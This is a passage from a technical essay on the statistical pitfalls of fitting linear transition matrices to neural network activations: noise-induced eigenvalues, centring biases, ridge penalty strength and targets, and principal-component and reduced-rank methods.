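| 3,686 | 1.00 | 410 | 3.0 | 1,638 |
| 4,506 | 0.91 | 0 | 3.2 | 1,843 |
| 6,144 | 0.67 | 0 | 1.4 | 1,024 |
| 8,192 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 | about 0 |
| 20,480 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 40,960 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |

When the number of transitions n is between d/2 and 2d, noise therefore produces modes that appear to grow. In the earlier example with d = 2,048 and n = 3,600, the eigenvalue disc has radius 1.15 and about 248 modes lie outside the unit circle. The squared radius equals the variance part of the held-out error when σ² = 1, so both peak near n = d and fall slowly as n increases beyond it. Shrinking the disc to a radius of 0.1 takes about 101d transitions, or 414,000 at width 4,096.

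Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others. With more than d samples, this does not change the disc of eigenvalues, as long as the current and next states have the same covariance. This is because rescaling the coordinates to give every direction equal variance does not change A's eigenvalues, and the rescaled data match the equal-variance case above. With fewer than d samples, unequal variances make the disc larger than the formula gives, because fewer directions are effectively available to fit the noise.

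Nearly all of these eigenvalues are complex. *Pfaffian point process for the Gaussian real generalised eigenvalue problem* (2009) gives the expected number of real ones at n = d as about √(πd/2), which is 80 out of 4,096. When n is much smaller than d, the matrix XᵀX is close to d times the identity, so X⁺Y is close to a plain Gaussian matrix. *Asymptotics of the real eigenvalue distribution for the real spherical ensemble* (2025) quotes √(2N/π) as the expected number of real eigenvalues for a Gaussian matrix of size N. With 200 transitions, that is about 11. The other 189 or so form complex pairs, so about 95% of the nonzero modes would appear rotational. Mostly complex eigenvalues are therefore not evidence of rotational dynamics, at least when the fit has this little data.

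### One long trajectory of noise

The disc formula does not apply to a single trajectory, where each next state is also the current state of the following transition. With n well below d, fitting a trajectory of white noise produces eigenvalues far closer to the unit circle than fitting the same number of separate pairs.

Call the states z₀, z₁, …, zₙ, so that X holds z₀ to zₙ₋₁ and Y holds z₁ to zₙ. The nonzero eigenvalues are again those of X⁺Y. Since X⁺X is the identity, X⁺ turns the j-th column of X into a vector with a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. Every column of Y except the last is also a column of X, so only the last column of X⁺Y contains anything that depends on the data. For n = 4 the matrix is

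```
[ 0  0  0  c₀ ]
[ 1  0  0  c₁ ]
[ 0  1  0  c₂ ]
[ 0  0  1  c₃ ]
```

where c = X⁺zₙ contains the coefficients of the last state when least squares writes it as a combination of the earlier ones. This is a companion matrix. Hirsh, Harris and colleagues (2019), in *Centering Data Improves the Dynamic Mode Decomposition*, describe it as the original formulation of DMD, and they warn that with noisy measurements it yields one mode per transition even if the true system has only a few.

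The eigenvalues of a companion matrix are the roots of

λⁿ − cₙ₋₁λⁿ⁻¹ − … − c₁λ − c₀ = 0.

The product of the roots equals c₀ up to sign, so the geometric mean of their moduli is |c₀|^(1/n).

In white noise, two different states are nearly perpendicular when d is large. The coefficient c₀ is roughly the dot product of the first and last states divided by the squared length of a state. This ratio is typically about √d/d = 1/√d, or 1/64 at width 4,096. With n = 50, the geometric mean is (1/64)^(1/50), or about 0.92. It changes little with c₀, since a coefficient ten times smaller still gives 0.88. Fifty separate pairs of noise states at the same width would give a disc of radius 0.11.

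The difference arises because the fitted matrix has to reproduce the whole chain, carrying z₀ to z₁, z₁ to z₂ and so on, through states of roughly equal length. If the last state were exactly perpendicular to all the others, the chain would end there and every eigenvalue would be zero. A small accidental overlap with the first state closes the chain into a loop. If c₀ were the only nonzero coefficient, the equation would be λ⁵⁰ = 1/64, and its 50 roots would sit 7.2 degrees apart on a circle of radius 0.92. The other coefficients are of similar size and scatter the roots somewhat. A researcher would see about two dozen oscillations, with periods from two steps up to about 50, each losing roughly 8% of its amplitude per step.

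*The zeros of random polynomials cluster uniformly near the unit circle* (Hughes and Nikeghbali, 2007) proves a general version of this pattern. The roots of a high-degree polynomial gather near the unit circle, with evenly spread angles, unless its first or last coefficient is extremely small compared with the sum of all the coefficients. The coefficients do not have to be independent. For a 500-step noise trajectory at width 4,096, with coefficients of typical size, the paper's bound implies that at most about 12% of the eigenvalues have modulus below 0.9.

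Using several trajectories does not remove the effect if they total fewer than d transitions. The same calculation works with a determinant in place of c₀. For 100 separate noise trajectories of 20 transitions each at width 4,096, the geometric mean modulus is about 0.90.

A long trajectory somewhat limits false growth once n exceeds d. X and Y contain the same vectors except for the two end states, so their total squared lengths along any direction are nearly equal. An eigenvalue can be well above 1 only if an end state dominates its direction. Many strongly growing noise modes are mainly a problem for isolated transitions or very short trajectories.

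Centring the data, by subtracting the average of all n + 1 states from every state, can make the oscillations look even cleaner. The centred states sum to zero, so the last one is minus the sum of the others and every coefficient in c is exactly −1. The eigenvalues are then the (n + 1)-th roots of unity except 1. Chen, Tu and Rowley described this effect in *Variants of dynamic mode decomposition*. For a trajectory of 51 states, the fit gives 25 undamped oscillations with periods of 51, 25.5, 17 and so on, regardless of the data.

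*Mean Subtraction and Mode Selection in Dynamic Mode Decomposition* (Seenivasaharagavan, Korda and colleagues, 2021) proves that subtracting the mean cannot produce eigenvalues that are exactly roots of unity when the states follow a linear map and the trajectory is longer than the dimension of the system. The paper therefore suggests treating roots of unity as a sign that there is too little data. Hirsh and colleagues defend centring on similar grounds, but subtract the means of X and Y separately, which is equivalent to fitting an intercept. That version avoids exact roots of unity, but a short noise trajectory still gives eigenvalues with moduli near 1. As d grows, the geometric mean of the nonzero moduli approaches n^(−1/(n−1)), which is again 0.92 for n = 50.

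Harris, Benisty and Talmon (2026), in *Geometric Mode-Selection Scores for Delay-Coordinates Dynamic Mode Decomposition*, found a related effect in simulations. They stacked several consecutive states into one vector, a common way to give a linear model more memory, and fitted 15 modes to signals that contained three. Over 500 trials at each stack length, the false eigenvalues moved towards the unit circle as the stack grew, though some remained much smaller. They note that without stacking, false eigenvalues often lie well inside the circle. Their fits keep only a few directions, so they don't reproduce the chain of states as a full-width fit does. They agree with the derivation above about the untruncated pseudoinverse solution, writing that it "models noise as dynamics".

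### Measurement noise makes modes decay too fast

The remaining problems can persist with any amount of data. Measurement noise is random error in the recorded states that doesn't affect what the system does next. Least squares allows for error in Y but treats X as exact, so noise in X shrinks the coefficients.

Take one direction in which the true state has variance v and follows a single coefficient a, and add measurement noise of variance s². The covariance between consecutive recorded states is still av, but the variance of the recorded state is v + s². With enough data, the fitted coefficient is

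a × v/(v + s²).

If a = 0.99 and the noise variance is 5% of the true variance, the fit gives a = 0.943. The component then appears to halve in 12 steps instead of 69.

Dawson and colleagues derive the matrix version for small noise. The expected fit is A(I − E(NNᵀ)(XXᵀ)⁻¹), where N is the noise in X. The correction is largest in directions where the states vary least, so the fit underestimates persistence most for weak modes. In 1,000 simulated trials of a two-dimensional oscillator with no decay, each 100 time steps long, the average fitted eigenvalue showed decay. Adding time steps reduced the error in A until it levelled off at a value proportional to the noise variance. Dawson and colleagues estimate that bias outweighs random error once √n times the signal-to-noise ratio exceeds √d.

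A computer records activations exactly, apart from rounding, so there is little ordinary measurement noise. But hidden states contain information that is specific to one step. Suppose that, in some direction, part of the state follows the topic of a text and changes slowly, while another part reflects the current word and is gone at the next token. The word-specific part acts like measurement noise, so the fitted eigenvalue understates how long the topic information lasts. The matrix can still be the best linear predictor one step ahead, because the current state does not separate the two parts, but the eigenvalue is not the topic's decay rate.

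Comparing one-step and two-step fits can expose this. If the component really decayed by a factor of 0.943 per step, a regression of each state on the state two steps earlier would give 0.943², or 0.889. In the example with measurement noise, the regression instead gives 0.99²/1.05, or 0.933.

Dawson and colleagues also propose corrections, one of which fits the dynamics forwards and backwards in time and combines the forward matrix with the inverse of the backward one so that the biases cancel. This is risky for activations. For a stationary process with a coefficient of 0.5, driven by fresh noise, the forward and backward regressions both give 0.5. Inverting the backward result gives 2, so the combined estimate is √(0.5 × 2) = 1, which wrongly implies that the process does not decay. Dawson and colleagues acknowledge that the correction also compensates for noise that drives the system,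 which they say may or may not be desirable. The correction also makes no difference to an untruncated fit with n below d, which already reproduces the data exactly.

Pure noise is the limiting case, in which nothing carries over from one step to the next. With plenty of data, the fitted matrix is close to zero, as it should be, but scoring it on increments is misleading. An increment has twice the variance of a state, and predicting zero for the next state explains half of the increment's variance. The held-out R² on increments is therefore 0.5, even though there are no dynamics and no overfitting. The same fit also beats the identity baseline by a wide margin, since that baseline has a held-out R² of −1 on states. Predicting the mean is the informative baseline for white noise.

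### Short trajectories and their means

States from different prompts often have different averages. Centring each trajectory on its own mean before fitting removes these differences, but it also biases the estimated persistence downwards when trajectories are short. The mean includes later states, so subtracting it from the current state also subtracts a small fraction of each later one. Economists call this the Nickell bias, after Stephen Nickell's 1981 analysis of data that follow many people or firms over a few years.

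For white noise with T transitions per trajectory, centring the current and next states separately gives an expected coefficient of −1/T. At T = 20, every direction appears to have an eigenvalue of −0.05, a slight tendency to reverse. The bias is larger for persistent states. With 20 transitions and a true coefficient of 0.9, Nickell's formula gives a fitted value of 0.78, which reduces the apparent halving time from 6.6 steps to 2.8. A random walk, which has a coefficient of 1 and no tendency to return anywhere, gets a fitted value of 0.86, which someone could easily interpret as attraction towards a stable state.

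These figures are the limits for a very large number of trajectories, so collecting more trajectories of the same length does not reduce the bias. Longer trajectories reduce it roughly in proportion to 1/T.

Subtracting one overall mean avoids the Nickell bias but biases the fitted coefficient upward when trajectories have different means. Suppose the states are white noise around a mean that is fixed within each trajectory. If differences between trajectories account for half of the variance, the fitted coefficient is 0.5, even though the noise at one step has no effect on the next. The more the means differ between prompts, the closer the coefficient gets to 1. Fitting once with the overall mean subtracted and once with each trajectory's own mean subtracted gives a rough range for the persistence of the dynamics within a trajectory, and the range narrows as the trajectories get longer.

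### Transitions between unrelated runs

If a researcher stacks the states from all runs into one array and pairs each column with the next, they also pair the last state of one run with the first state of the next run, which isn't a real transition. A run with 20 true transitions has 21 states, so about one pair in 21, or 4.8%, is false.

Such a small share of false pairs can dominate the fit because their steps are so large. A jump between two unrelated states has twice the variance of the states. If ordinary increments have 2% of that variance, the false pairs account for about 83% of the total squared change in the data. For a stationary process with a true coefficient of 0.9, the same share of false pairs pulls the estimate down to about 0.86.

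The artefact is more distinctive when every run follows a similar path. Recording the input to a 32-layer model's first layer and the output of every layer gives 33 states per token. Joining the passes for many tokens into one sequence makes the states move from the first layer to the last, jump back and start again. The fit then tends to contain oscillations with periods of 33 steps and fractions of 33, even though the network never feeds its last layer back into its first.

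Building X and Y run by run, as Dey does, prevents false transitions between runs. The number of columns in X should equal the total number of states minus the number of runs. Shuffled or filtered datasets need the same check, because removing a token from the middle of a run also creates a false transition.

### Symptoms and causes

| Symptom | Likely cause | Tempting misreading |
|---|---|---|
| In-sample R² of 1, or close to d/n | Too many coefficients for the data | The dynamics are linear |
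| Rank equal to the number of transitions, all other eigenvalues zero | Minimum-norm solution | Low-dimensional dynamics, or strong contraction |
| Many eigenvalues above 1 in modulus, with n between d/2 and 2d | Amplified noise from separate pairs or very short runs | The network amplifies certain directions |
| Nearly all nonzero eigenvalues complex | Normal behaviour of large random matrices | Rotational dynamics |
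| A ring of eigenvalues just inside the unit circle, with evenly spread angles | Long trajectories, but fewer than d transitions in total | Slowly decaying oscillations |
| Eigenvalues at the (n + 1)-th roots of unity | One mean subtracted from a single short trajectory | Undamped oscillations |
| Fast decay in weak directions that more data does not change | Measurement noise, or content specific to one step | The network forgets quickly |
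| Held-out R² near 0.5 on increments | States that scatter around a fixed mean | Strong dynamics pulling the state back |
| Faster decay in shorter trajectories | Centring each trajectory separately | A stable state that attracts the network |
| Eigenvalues near 1 that fall when each trajectory has its own mean | Differences between prompts | Long memory |
| Oscillation with the same period as the length of a run | Joined trajectories | A cycle in the computation |

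## Ridge penalties, their strength and their target

Much of the false structure in a fitted matrix comes from dividing by small singular values. Ridge regression limits the damage by adding a cost for large entries, so that A minimises

‖Y − AX‖² + λ‖A‖²,

where ‖·‖² means the sum of squared entries. The user has to choose the strength λ and, less obviously, the matrix that the penalty pulls A towards. Both choices affect the eigenvalues.

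### Two forms of the solution

The minimiser has two equivalent forms:

A = YXᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹ = Y(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀ.

The ridge solution can be written as YXᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹ or as Y(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀ, and the two are equal because Xᵀ(XXᵀ + λI) = (XᵀX + λI)Xᵀ. The first form inverts a d-by-d matrix and needs only the running sums XXᵀ and YXᵀ. *Echo* (Sridhar and Johansen, 2026) uses it inside a language model that fits a small transition matrix to features of the text it has read so far. The second form inverts an n-by-n matrix, which takes much less computation when n is below d. With 300 transitions at width 4,096, each solve has 300 unknowns instead of 4,096. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) uses this form to map vectors from one model into another. In either form, subtracting the means of X and Y first keeps the penalty from shrinking the intercept.

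Let u be a principal direction of the current states and s the corresponding singular value of X. Ridge multiplies what the unpenalised fit does to u by

s² / (s² + λ).

The ridge penalty scales the data's effect on the fit along each singular direction of X by s²/(s² + λ), where s is the singular value for that direction. This factor is close to one when s² is far above λ, one half when s² = λ, and close to zero when s² is far below λ. The sum of the factors over all directions is the effective degrees of freedom, which equals the rank of X when λ is zero and falls towards zero as λ grows. It is in effect the number of coefficients in each row of A that the data still determine.

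### The scale of λ

The effect of a given λ depends on the scale of the data, because s² for a direction is the number of transitions times the variance of the states along it. With 5,000 transitions, a direction of variance 0.01 has s² = 50, so λ = 1 shrinks the coefficients along it by 2%. For a direction of variance 1, the same λ shrinks them by 0.02%. Multiplying every state by 10 would make the penalty a hundred times weaker. So the λ = 1 that Carson and Reisizadeh call modest could be strong or negligible, depending on the variance of their states.

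Papers also define λ differently. *Adapting Linear-Time Architectures for Tabular In-Context Learning* (2026) averages the squared error over the n samples but not the penalty, so nλ appears in the solution. *Linear Matrix Inequality Approaches to Koopman Operator Approximation* (2021) divides both by n, so λ is unchanged. With 5,000 transitions, a reported λ of 0.001 is an effective penalty of 5 under the first convention and 0.001 under the second.

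Many small fixed penalties are chosen for numerical stability. *KoopmanFlow* (2026), a method for controlling robots, uses λ = 0.001 in all its experiments, a value described as large enough to prevent numerical explosions during collisions and small enough to preserve fast signals. Sridhar and Johansen also use 0.001, after dividing all features by the length of the longest. At that scale, the penalty halves the fitted coefficient along a direction only if the squared values along that direction sum to 0.001 over the whole text. Neither example is a reason to expect that a penalty of 0.001 will prevent overfitting in a full-width fit.

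### Choosing the strength

One way to express the penalty without units is to set λ to a fraction c of the average eigenvalue of XXᵀ, which is its trace divided by d. *FlowCred* (2026), a training method for video generators, uses this rule with c = 0.001 on a much smaller matrix. Murphy and Brostow divide the trace by n instead of d, so with n = d/10, the same c gives a penalty ten times larger.

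If the ridge penalty is set to c times the average variance across directions, a few high-variance directions can raise the average and make ridge shrink the other directions much more. Suppose 4,095 directions have variance 0.01 and one has variance 1,000. With c = 0.01, ridge shrinks the coefficient for a low-variance direction by 20%, compared with 1% if the outlier were absent.

A second way is to estimate the best λ from the noise. If the states vary equally in all directions, the λ that minimises expected prediction error for one row β of A is

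λ = dσ² / ‖β‖².

This follows from treating the d entries of β as random draws with variance ‖β‖²/d. If the noise and coefficients are Gaussian, the best estimate of β given the data is ridge with λ equal to the noise variance σ² divided by the coefficient variance. For the whole matrix, σ² and ‖β‖² are replaced by their sums over the rows.

Written as a fraction of the average eigenvalue, the same optimum is

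c = (d/n) × (1 − R²\*) / R²\*,

where R²\* is again the score of the best possible linear map. If n = d and that map would explain half the variance, λ should equal the average eigenvalue. A value of c = 0.001 would be a thousand times too small.

The table uses the earlier example, with a predictable variance of 4 and a noise variance of 1. With unit-variance states at width 4,096, the optimal λ is 1,024 for every n.

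| n/d | n at width 4,096 | Effective degrees of freedom | Held-out R², no penalty | Held-out R², λ = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 410 | 320 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 2,048 | 1,470 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| 0.9 | 3,686 | 2,330 | −1.08 | 0.46 |
| 1.1 | 4,506 | 2,640 | −1.20 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 8,192 | 3,380 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 20,480 | 3,860 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Ridge removes the error peak near n = d, so more data always helps. It does almost nothing at 410 transitions, where the problem is missing information. A λ of 1 would barely help at n = 3,686, because it shrinks the fit along even the weakest sampled direction (s² of about 11) by only 8%.

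Hastie and colleagues prove that optimally tuned ridge beats the minimum-norm fit at every ratio of n to d when the states vary equally in all directions. The result can change when the true coefficients line up with the strongest directions. In their model of states close to a low-dimensional subspace, the best λ goes to zero when d is much larger than n, because the many weak directions already act like a penalty on the strong ones and adding another only increases the bias. Real activations may be closer to this case, so it is safer to start a search at dσ²/‖β‖² and choose the λ that best predicts held-out trajectories.

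### Shrinking towards zero or the identity

The penalty can pull A towards any chosen matrix A₀ by charging for ‖A − A₀‖² instead of ‖A‖². Ballarin (2021), in *Ridge Regularized Estimation of VAR Models for Inference*, studies this version for vector autoregressions, the economists' term for models that predict several series from their own past. For a transition matrix the solution is

A = A₀ + (Y − A₀X)Xᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹.

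The matrix A − I is the ordinary ridge fit to the increments when A₀ = I. Adding a penalty therefore breaks the equivalence between predicting states and predicting increments.

Ridge is equivalent to running least squares on the dataset plus d invented transitions. Each invented transition starts at a distance √λ from the mean along a different coordinate axis. It moves to the mean in one step if the target is zero, and stays where it is if the target is the identity. The invented transitions largely determine the fit in directions with little real data.

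Suppose a direction has a true coefficient of 0.9, so a deviation along it halves in 6.6 steps, and s² = λ. Shrinking towards zero gives an estimate of 0.45, which halves a deviation in under one step. Shrinking towards the identity gives 0.95, which takes 13.5 steps. With the same data and the same λ, the first fit looks like an attractor, a region that the network quickly pulls its state back to, while the second looks like long memory.

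The disagreement is easy to measure, because the two fitted matrices differ by exactly λ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹. The average eigenvalue is therefore higher under the identity target by

1 − (effective degrees of freedom)/d.

In the table row with 3,686 transitions, that is 0.43, so a fit to increments with that penalty would give an average eigenvalue of about 0.43 even for pure noise. Anyone reporting eigenvalues from a ridge fit should give this number, or fit with both targets and show how much the eigenvalues change.

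### Which target suits which network

In theory, the better ridge target is the one closer to the true coefficients. *Optimal Explicit and Implicit Regularization Strengths in High-Dimensional Continual Linear Regression* (Karpel and Soudry, 2026) analyses ridge with an arbitrary starting point, for a model that is fitted to a series of tasks and penalised for moving away from its previous solution. When all tasks share the same true coefficients, the error depends on those coefficients only through their difference from the starting point. So ‖β‖² in the formula for the best λ becomes the squared distance from β to the target, and the best λ is larger when the target is closer.

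For states with equal variance in every direction, there is a simple rule for choosing between the two targets. Expanding the square gives

‖A − I‖² = ‖A‖² − 2 tr(A) + d,

so the identity is closer whenever the average eigenvalue of the true matrix exceeds one half. Under the same assumption, and if the variance stays the same from one step to the next, this is also when the identity baseline beats predicting the mean. Comparing the two baselines therefore gives a quick indication of which target to use, before fitting any matrix.

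For linear maps between transformer layers, the identity is a better default ridge target than zero. *Identity Matters in Deep Learning* (2016) points out that a residual layer with all its weights at zero passes its input through unchanged, whereas a standard layer outputs zero. Shrinking a layer map towards zero therefore assumes that the network erases the residual stream unless the data show otherwise. The tuned lens, from *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), already shrinks towards the identity. It learns a map from each intermediate layer to the final one, to read off what the model would predict at that point. As *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) explains, the tuned lens code learns only the map's difference from the identity, so the penalty on its weights shrinks that difference towards zero.

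The choice of target can affect a ridge fit's held-out R² more than the data do. When A = 0.9·I at width 4,096, with 5,000 independent transitions and states of variance 1, the best possible held-out R² is 0.81. Ridge towards zero reaches 0.56 at its best λ, and ridge towards the identity reaches 0.80. But the identity baseline also scores 0.80, so almost all of the advantage comes from the target. A fit that shrinks towards the identity therefore has to be judged by its held-out R² on increments.

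For a plain recurrent network, zero is usually a more sensible target than the identity. Without recurrent weights, the next state depends only on the new input, so shrinking towards zero assumes no memory unless there is evidence of it in the data. The identity, or a fraction of it, is more natural for gated networks, which carry over a share of the old state at each step, and for networks that simulate continuous time in small steps, whose state changes only slightly per step. Zero is also the better target for token-to-token and sentence-to-sentence fits in transformers, because no residual connection links those states, although a strong identity baseline would be a reason to reconsider.

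A multiple of the identity, κI, is a reasonable compromise for the ridge target. The best κ for prediction is tr(YXᵀ)/tr(XXᵀ), a single number that even a small dataset determines well. The high-variance directions largely determine this κ, which is a weakness because the fit depends on κ most in the low-variance directions.

Economists have long disagreed about which target to use. Ballarin considers a zero target arguably inadequate for most economic series because they are so persistent, but also calls the random-walk target, which corresponds to the identity here, a strong and often unreasonable assumption. When the purpose is interpretation, I would also want the target to bias the fit against the claim being made. Evidence of long memory is more convincing from a fit that shrinks towards zero, and evidence of an attractor is more convincing from one that shrinks towards the identity.

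### Why better predictions do not make the eigenvalues trustworthy

Ridge suppresses noise. In the earlier example with 3,686 transitions of pure noise, a penalty of λ = 1,024 with a zero target shrinks the disc of false eigenvalues from a radius of 3.0 to 0.75, which eliminates the false growing modes. But thousands of false decaying modes remain, some of which lose only a quarter of their amplitude per step.

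No penalty provides information about directions that the data never visit. In those directions s is zero, so A acts exactly as the target does for any λ. For the recurrent network whose states stayed in ten of 256 dimensions, 246 of A's eigenvalues would still come entirely from the target, and would be all 0 or all 1 depending on the target.

Eigenvalues do not even move reliably towards the target. Suppose the unpenalised fit is

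```
A = [ 1    -0.5 ]
    [ 0.5   0   ]
```

with both eigenvalues equal to 0.5. The two coordinates are the principal directions, the first has four times the variance of the second, and λ equals s² for the second. Ridge towards zero then multiplies the first column by 0.8 and the second by 0.5. Every nonzero entry gets smaller, yet the eigenvalues become 0.64 and 0.16. The second coordinate was holding back the first, and the penalty weakened that feedback more than it weakened the persistence of the first coordinate.

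Ballarin found something similar in a simulated model that predicts two variables from their values at the last two time steps. Equal penalties on the coefficients for both time steps lowered the largest eigenvalue, but a large penalty on one set and almost none on the other raised it above its least-squares value.

A penalty can also reverse the order of the modes. Suppose one direction has variance 10 and a coefficient of 0.5, and another has variance 1 and a coefficient of 0.9. With 5,000 transitions and λ = 10,000, ridge towards zero gives 0.42 and 0.30, so the direction that decays faster appears more persistent. Murphy and Brostow show that as λ grows, the ridge matrix approaches YXᵀ/λ, which weights each direction's coefficient by its variance. Cross-validation can choose penalties close to this limit, as it did when they mapped vectors from image classifiers into language models using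 fewer than 600 class names.

Even a small error in A can move the eigenvalues a long way. Sridhar and Johansen use the Bauer–Fike theorem, which states that every eigenvalue of the fitted matrix lies within

(condition number of the eigenvectors) × (size of the error in A)

of some true eigenvalue. The condition number is 1 if the eigenvectors are perpendicular and large if some of them are nearly parallel. For example, the matrix with rows (0.9, 10) and (0, 0.8) has a condition number of about 200. Changing its zero entry to 0.001 moves the eigenvalues from 0.9 and 0.8 to 0.96 and 0.74.

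*Sharp Spectral Rates for Koopman Operator Learning* (2023) bounds the error of an estimated linear operator by the sum of a bias from regularisation, a bias from reducing the rank and a variance. Choosing λ for prediction reduces variance by adding some bias, which is sensible for forecasting but leaves the eigenvalues biased.

### Different penalties for different directions

A single λ works poorly when the true matrix differs from the target much more in some directions than in others. For one row of A, if each principal direction is treated separately, the best λ for a direction is the noise variance divided by the squared difference between the true coefficient and the target.

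A strong direction, with variance 1 and a difference of 0.5, needs λ = 4, while a weak one, with variance 0.01 and a difference of 0.01, needs λ = 10,000. Using λ = 10,000 for both would remove two thirds of the strong difference. Using λ = 4 for both would leave the weak coefficient with a standard error of 0.13, which is 13 times the difference being estimated.

Generalised ridge replaces λI with a positive definite matrix M:

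A = A₀ + (Y − A₀X)Xᵀ(XXᵀ + M)⁻¹.

A diagonal M gives each coordinate its own penalty, or each principal direction if the data are first rotated to those directions. Karpel and Soudry show that for inputs with equal variance, a single λ is the best diagonal penalty only if the true coefficients are all equally far from their starting values. When they differ from those values in only a few coordinates, n is below d and there is no noise, the error with the best single λ can be arbitrarily many times larger than with a good diagonal penalty. A layer that changes a few directions and passes on the rest would be such a case.

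They also tested this on images of handwritten digits, with 100 training images per task and artificial true coefficients. The diagonal penalty did substantially better when only 100 coefficients were nonzero, but a single λ was best when all the coefficients were equal. But they computed the diagonal penalty from a formula that includes the true coefficients, which are unknown in practice. Someone fitting activations would have to estimate thousands of penalties from data that already cannot determine the matrix. It is more realistic to sort the directions by variance into two or three groups and use one λ for each group. Even that may be hard to tune, since Ballarin found that with only two penalties, ridge had less bias than least squares only in a very thin region of settings.

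Other data can supply both the target and the penalty, as in MEMIT, a method for editing facts in a language model. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) gives MEMIT's update as a generalised ridge fit with the model's existing weights as the target A₀. The penalty matrix M is the average of kkᵀ over a large text corpus, where k is the input to the layer being edited. The penalty is heaviest in the directions where ordinary text produces the largest inputs, so that the edit disturbs other facts as little as possible.

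The same formula suits the earlier example of 300 transcripts of an unusual behaviour, which supply 6,000 transitions. A researcher can fit A₀ to plentiful ordinary text and then shrink the estimate for the rare transcripts towards it. If M is XXᵀ computed from the ordinary text, the result is identical to least squares on the two datasets combined. Multiplying M by a number below 1 gives the rare transcripts more weight.

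Ordinary ridge towards A₀ can also improve on least squares on the transcripts alone, which has an excess error of 2.15σ². If A₀ by itself has an excess error of 0.25σ² on the unusual transcripts, ridge with the best λ reduces it to 0.19σ², assuming the states have equal variance in every direction. Most of the improvement over least squares comes from A₀, and the estimate of how the unusual behaviour differs from normal text is still weak.

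For directions that no dataset covers, the network's average Jacobian is a more informative target than zero or the identity, because it describes how the network responds to small changes in its activations. A full-width fit that shrinks towards it would at least reflect the network's own behaviour in those directions. Murphy and Brostow compute average Jacobians from a few hundred short passages, for models of up to 32 billion parameters. Their Jacobians also sum effects on later tokens, so a fit that follows one token across layers would need only the same-token part.

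## Principal components and reduced-rank regression

Ridge regression keeps every direction and shrinks the coefficients. The other common response to scarce data is to assume that only a few directions matter and estimate the dynamics matrix only along those. Projection onto principal components keeps the directions in which the states vary most, while reduced-rank regression keeps those in which the next state is most predictable. Papers call both methods "low-rank", but they fail in different ways, and reduced-rank regression on its own still needs more transitions than dimensions.

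### Projecting onto principal components

This method replaces each state by k coordinates and fits a k-by-k matrix to them.

1. Subtract the means from X and Y, and compute the singular value decomposition X = USVᵀ. The columns of U are the principal directions, in order of decreasing variance.
2. Keep the first k columns of U, S and V, and call them Uₖ, Sₖ and Vₖ.
3. Compute B = UₖᵀYVₖSₖ⁻¹, the least-squares map from the projected current states to the projected next states.
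4. Find the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of B, and turn each eigenvector w into a mode of width d by computing Uₖw.

This is truncated DMD. Joshi and colleagues also take their modes from a reduced-rank operator. In one version they stack several consecutive states into one vector. Five states of width 4,096 give 20,480 coordinates, so some reduction is almost unavoidable.

The method needs little data because k replaces d in the formula for the excess error. With k = 40, about 400 transitions bring the excess down to 11% of the noise. But the noise is larger, because it includes everything the discarded directions would have predicted.

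When n exceeds d, B is exactly the top-left k-by-k block of the unrestricted solution YX⁺, written in principal-component coordinates. Truncation removes any influence that passes through a discarded direction and back, so the eigenvalues of B can be far from those of YX⁺ even with unlimited data.

Anyone comparing several fits should use the same basis for all of them, since otherwise the small matrices are in different coordinates. Kayal and Dashti, for example, fit one matrix per topic and compare the topics in a common space.

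### Reduced-rank regression

Reduced-rank regression assumes that the next state depends on the current one only through r linear combinations of its coordinates. *On The Degrees of Freedom of Reduced-rank Estimators in Multivariate Regression* (2012) calls these combinations effective linear factors and credits Izenman (1975) with naming the method. *High dimensional VAR with low rank transition* (Alquier, Bertin and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of many countries' GDP following a few continent-wide factors.

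1. Fit the unrestricted matrix Â = YX⁺.
2. Compute the fitted values Ŷ = ÂX.
3. Take the singular value decomposition of Ŷ and put its first r left singular vectors into a d-by-r matrix P.
4. Set Aᵣ = PPᵀÂ, which projects the predictions onto those r output directions.

No matrix of rank r has a smaller squared error on the data than Aᵣ. The error of any matrix A is ‖Y − Ŷ‖² + ‖Ŷ − AX‖², and only the second term depends on A. By the Eckart–Young theorem, the best rank-r approximation of Ŷ is PPᵀŶ, which equals AᵣX. *Learning Dynamical Systems via Koopman Operator Regression in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2022) points out that regression on principal components does not minimise the error under a rank limit.

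When n exceeds d, the running sums from the sample budget are enough to compute P, because its columns are the leading eigenvectors of YXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹XYᵀ.

| Model at width 4,096 | Formula | Numbers to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 40 principal components, given the basis | k² | 1,600 |
| Matrix of rank 40 | r(2d − r) | 326,080 |
| Full matrix | d² | 16,777,216 |

The count in the first row excludes the basis, which takes another 162,240 numbers to describe. Those numbers come from the current states alone, so noise in the next states cannot affect them. In reduced-rank regression, by contrast, both the r output directions and the r combinations of inputs depend on Y.

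Truncating the singular value decomposition of Â itself, instead of that of the fitted values, works badly because it ranks directions by the size of their coefficients, regardless of how much the states vary along them. The noisiest coefficients are often the largest, so this truncation tends to keep them.

*Low-Rank Dynamic Mode Decomposition* (Héas and Herzet, 2016) derives the optimal solution above for DMD and compares its error with the shortcut's. Statisticians already had this solution, which *Higher Order Reduced Rank Regression* (2025) credits to Davies and Tso. Héas and Herzet call the shortcut truncated DMD, a name most people use for the projection method. One test used a simulated convecting fluid with 1,024 coordinates, 50 transitions and starting states that spanned ten dimensions. With linear dynamics, the optimal solution's error vanished at rank 10, while the shortcut's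 vanished only at rank 50, the number of transitions.

In another test, they added noise to data from a rank-3 system. The shortcut's error was now several orders of magnitude above the optimum, and the shortcut lost the spatial pattern of the third eigenvector, which the optimal solution recovered fairly well. These are good reasons to avoid the shortcut, but all the reported errors are on the transitions used for fitting, so they are little evidence of how well the optimal solution predicts new data.

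### Variance against predictability

A direction can have little variance and still determine much of what happens next. Suppose a state has two coordinates that follow

```
x₁(next) = 5·x₂ + noise of variance 75
x₂(next) = 0.9·x₂ + noise of variance 0.19
```

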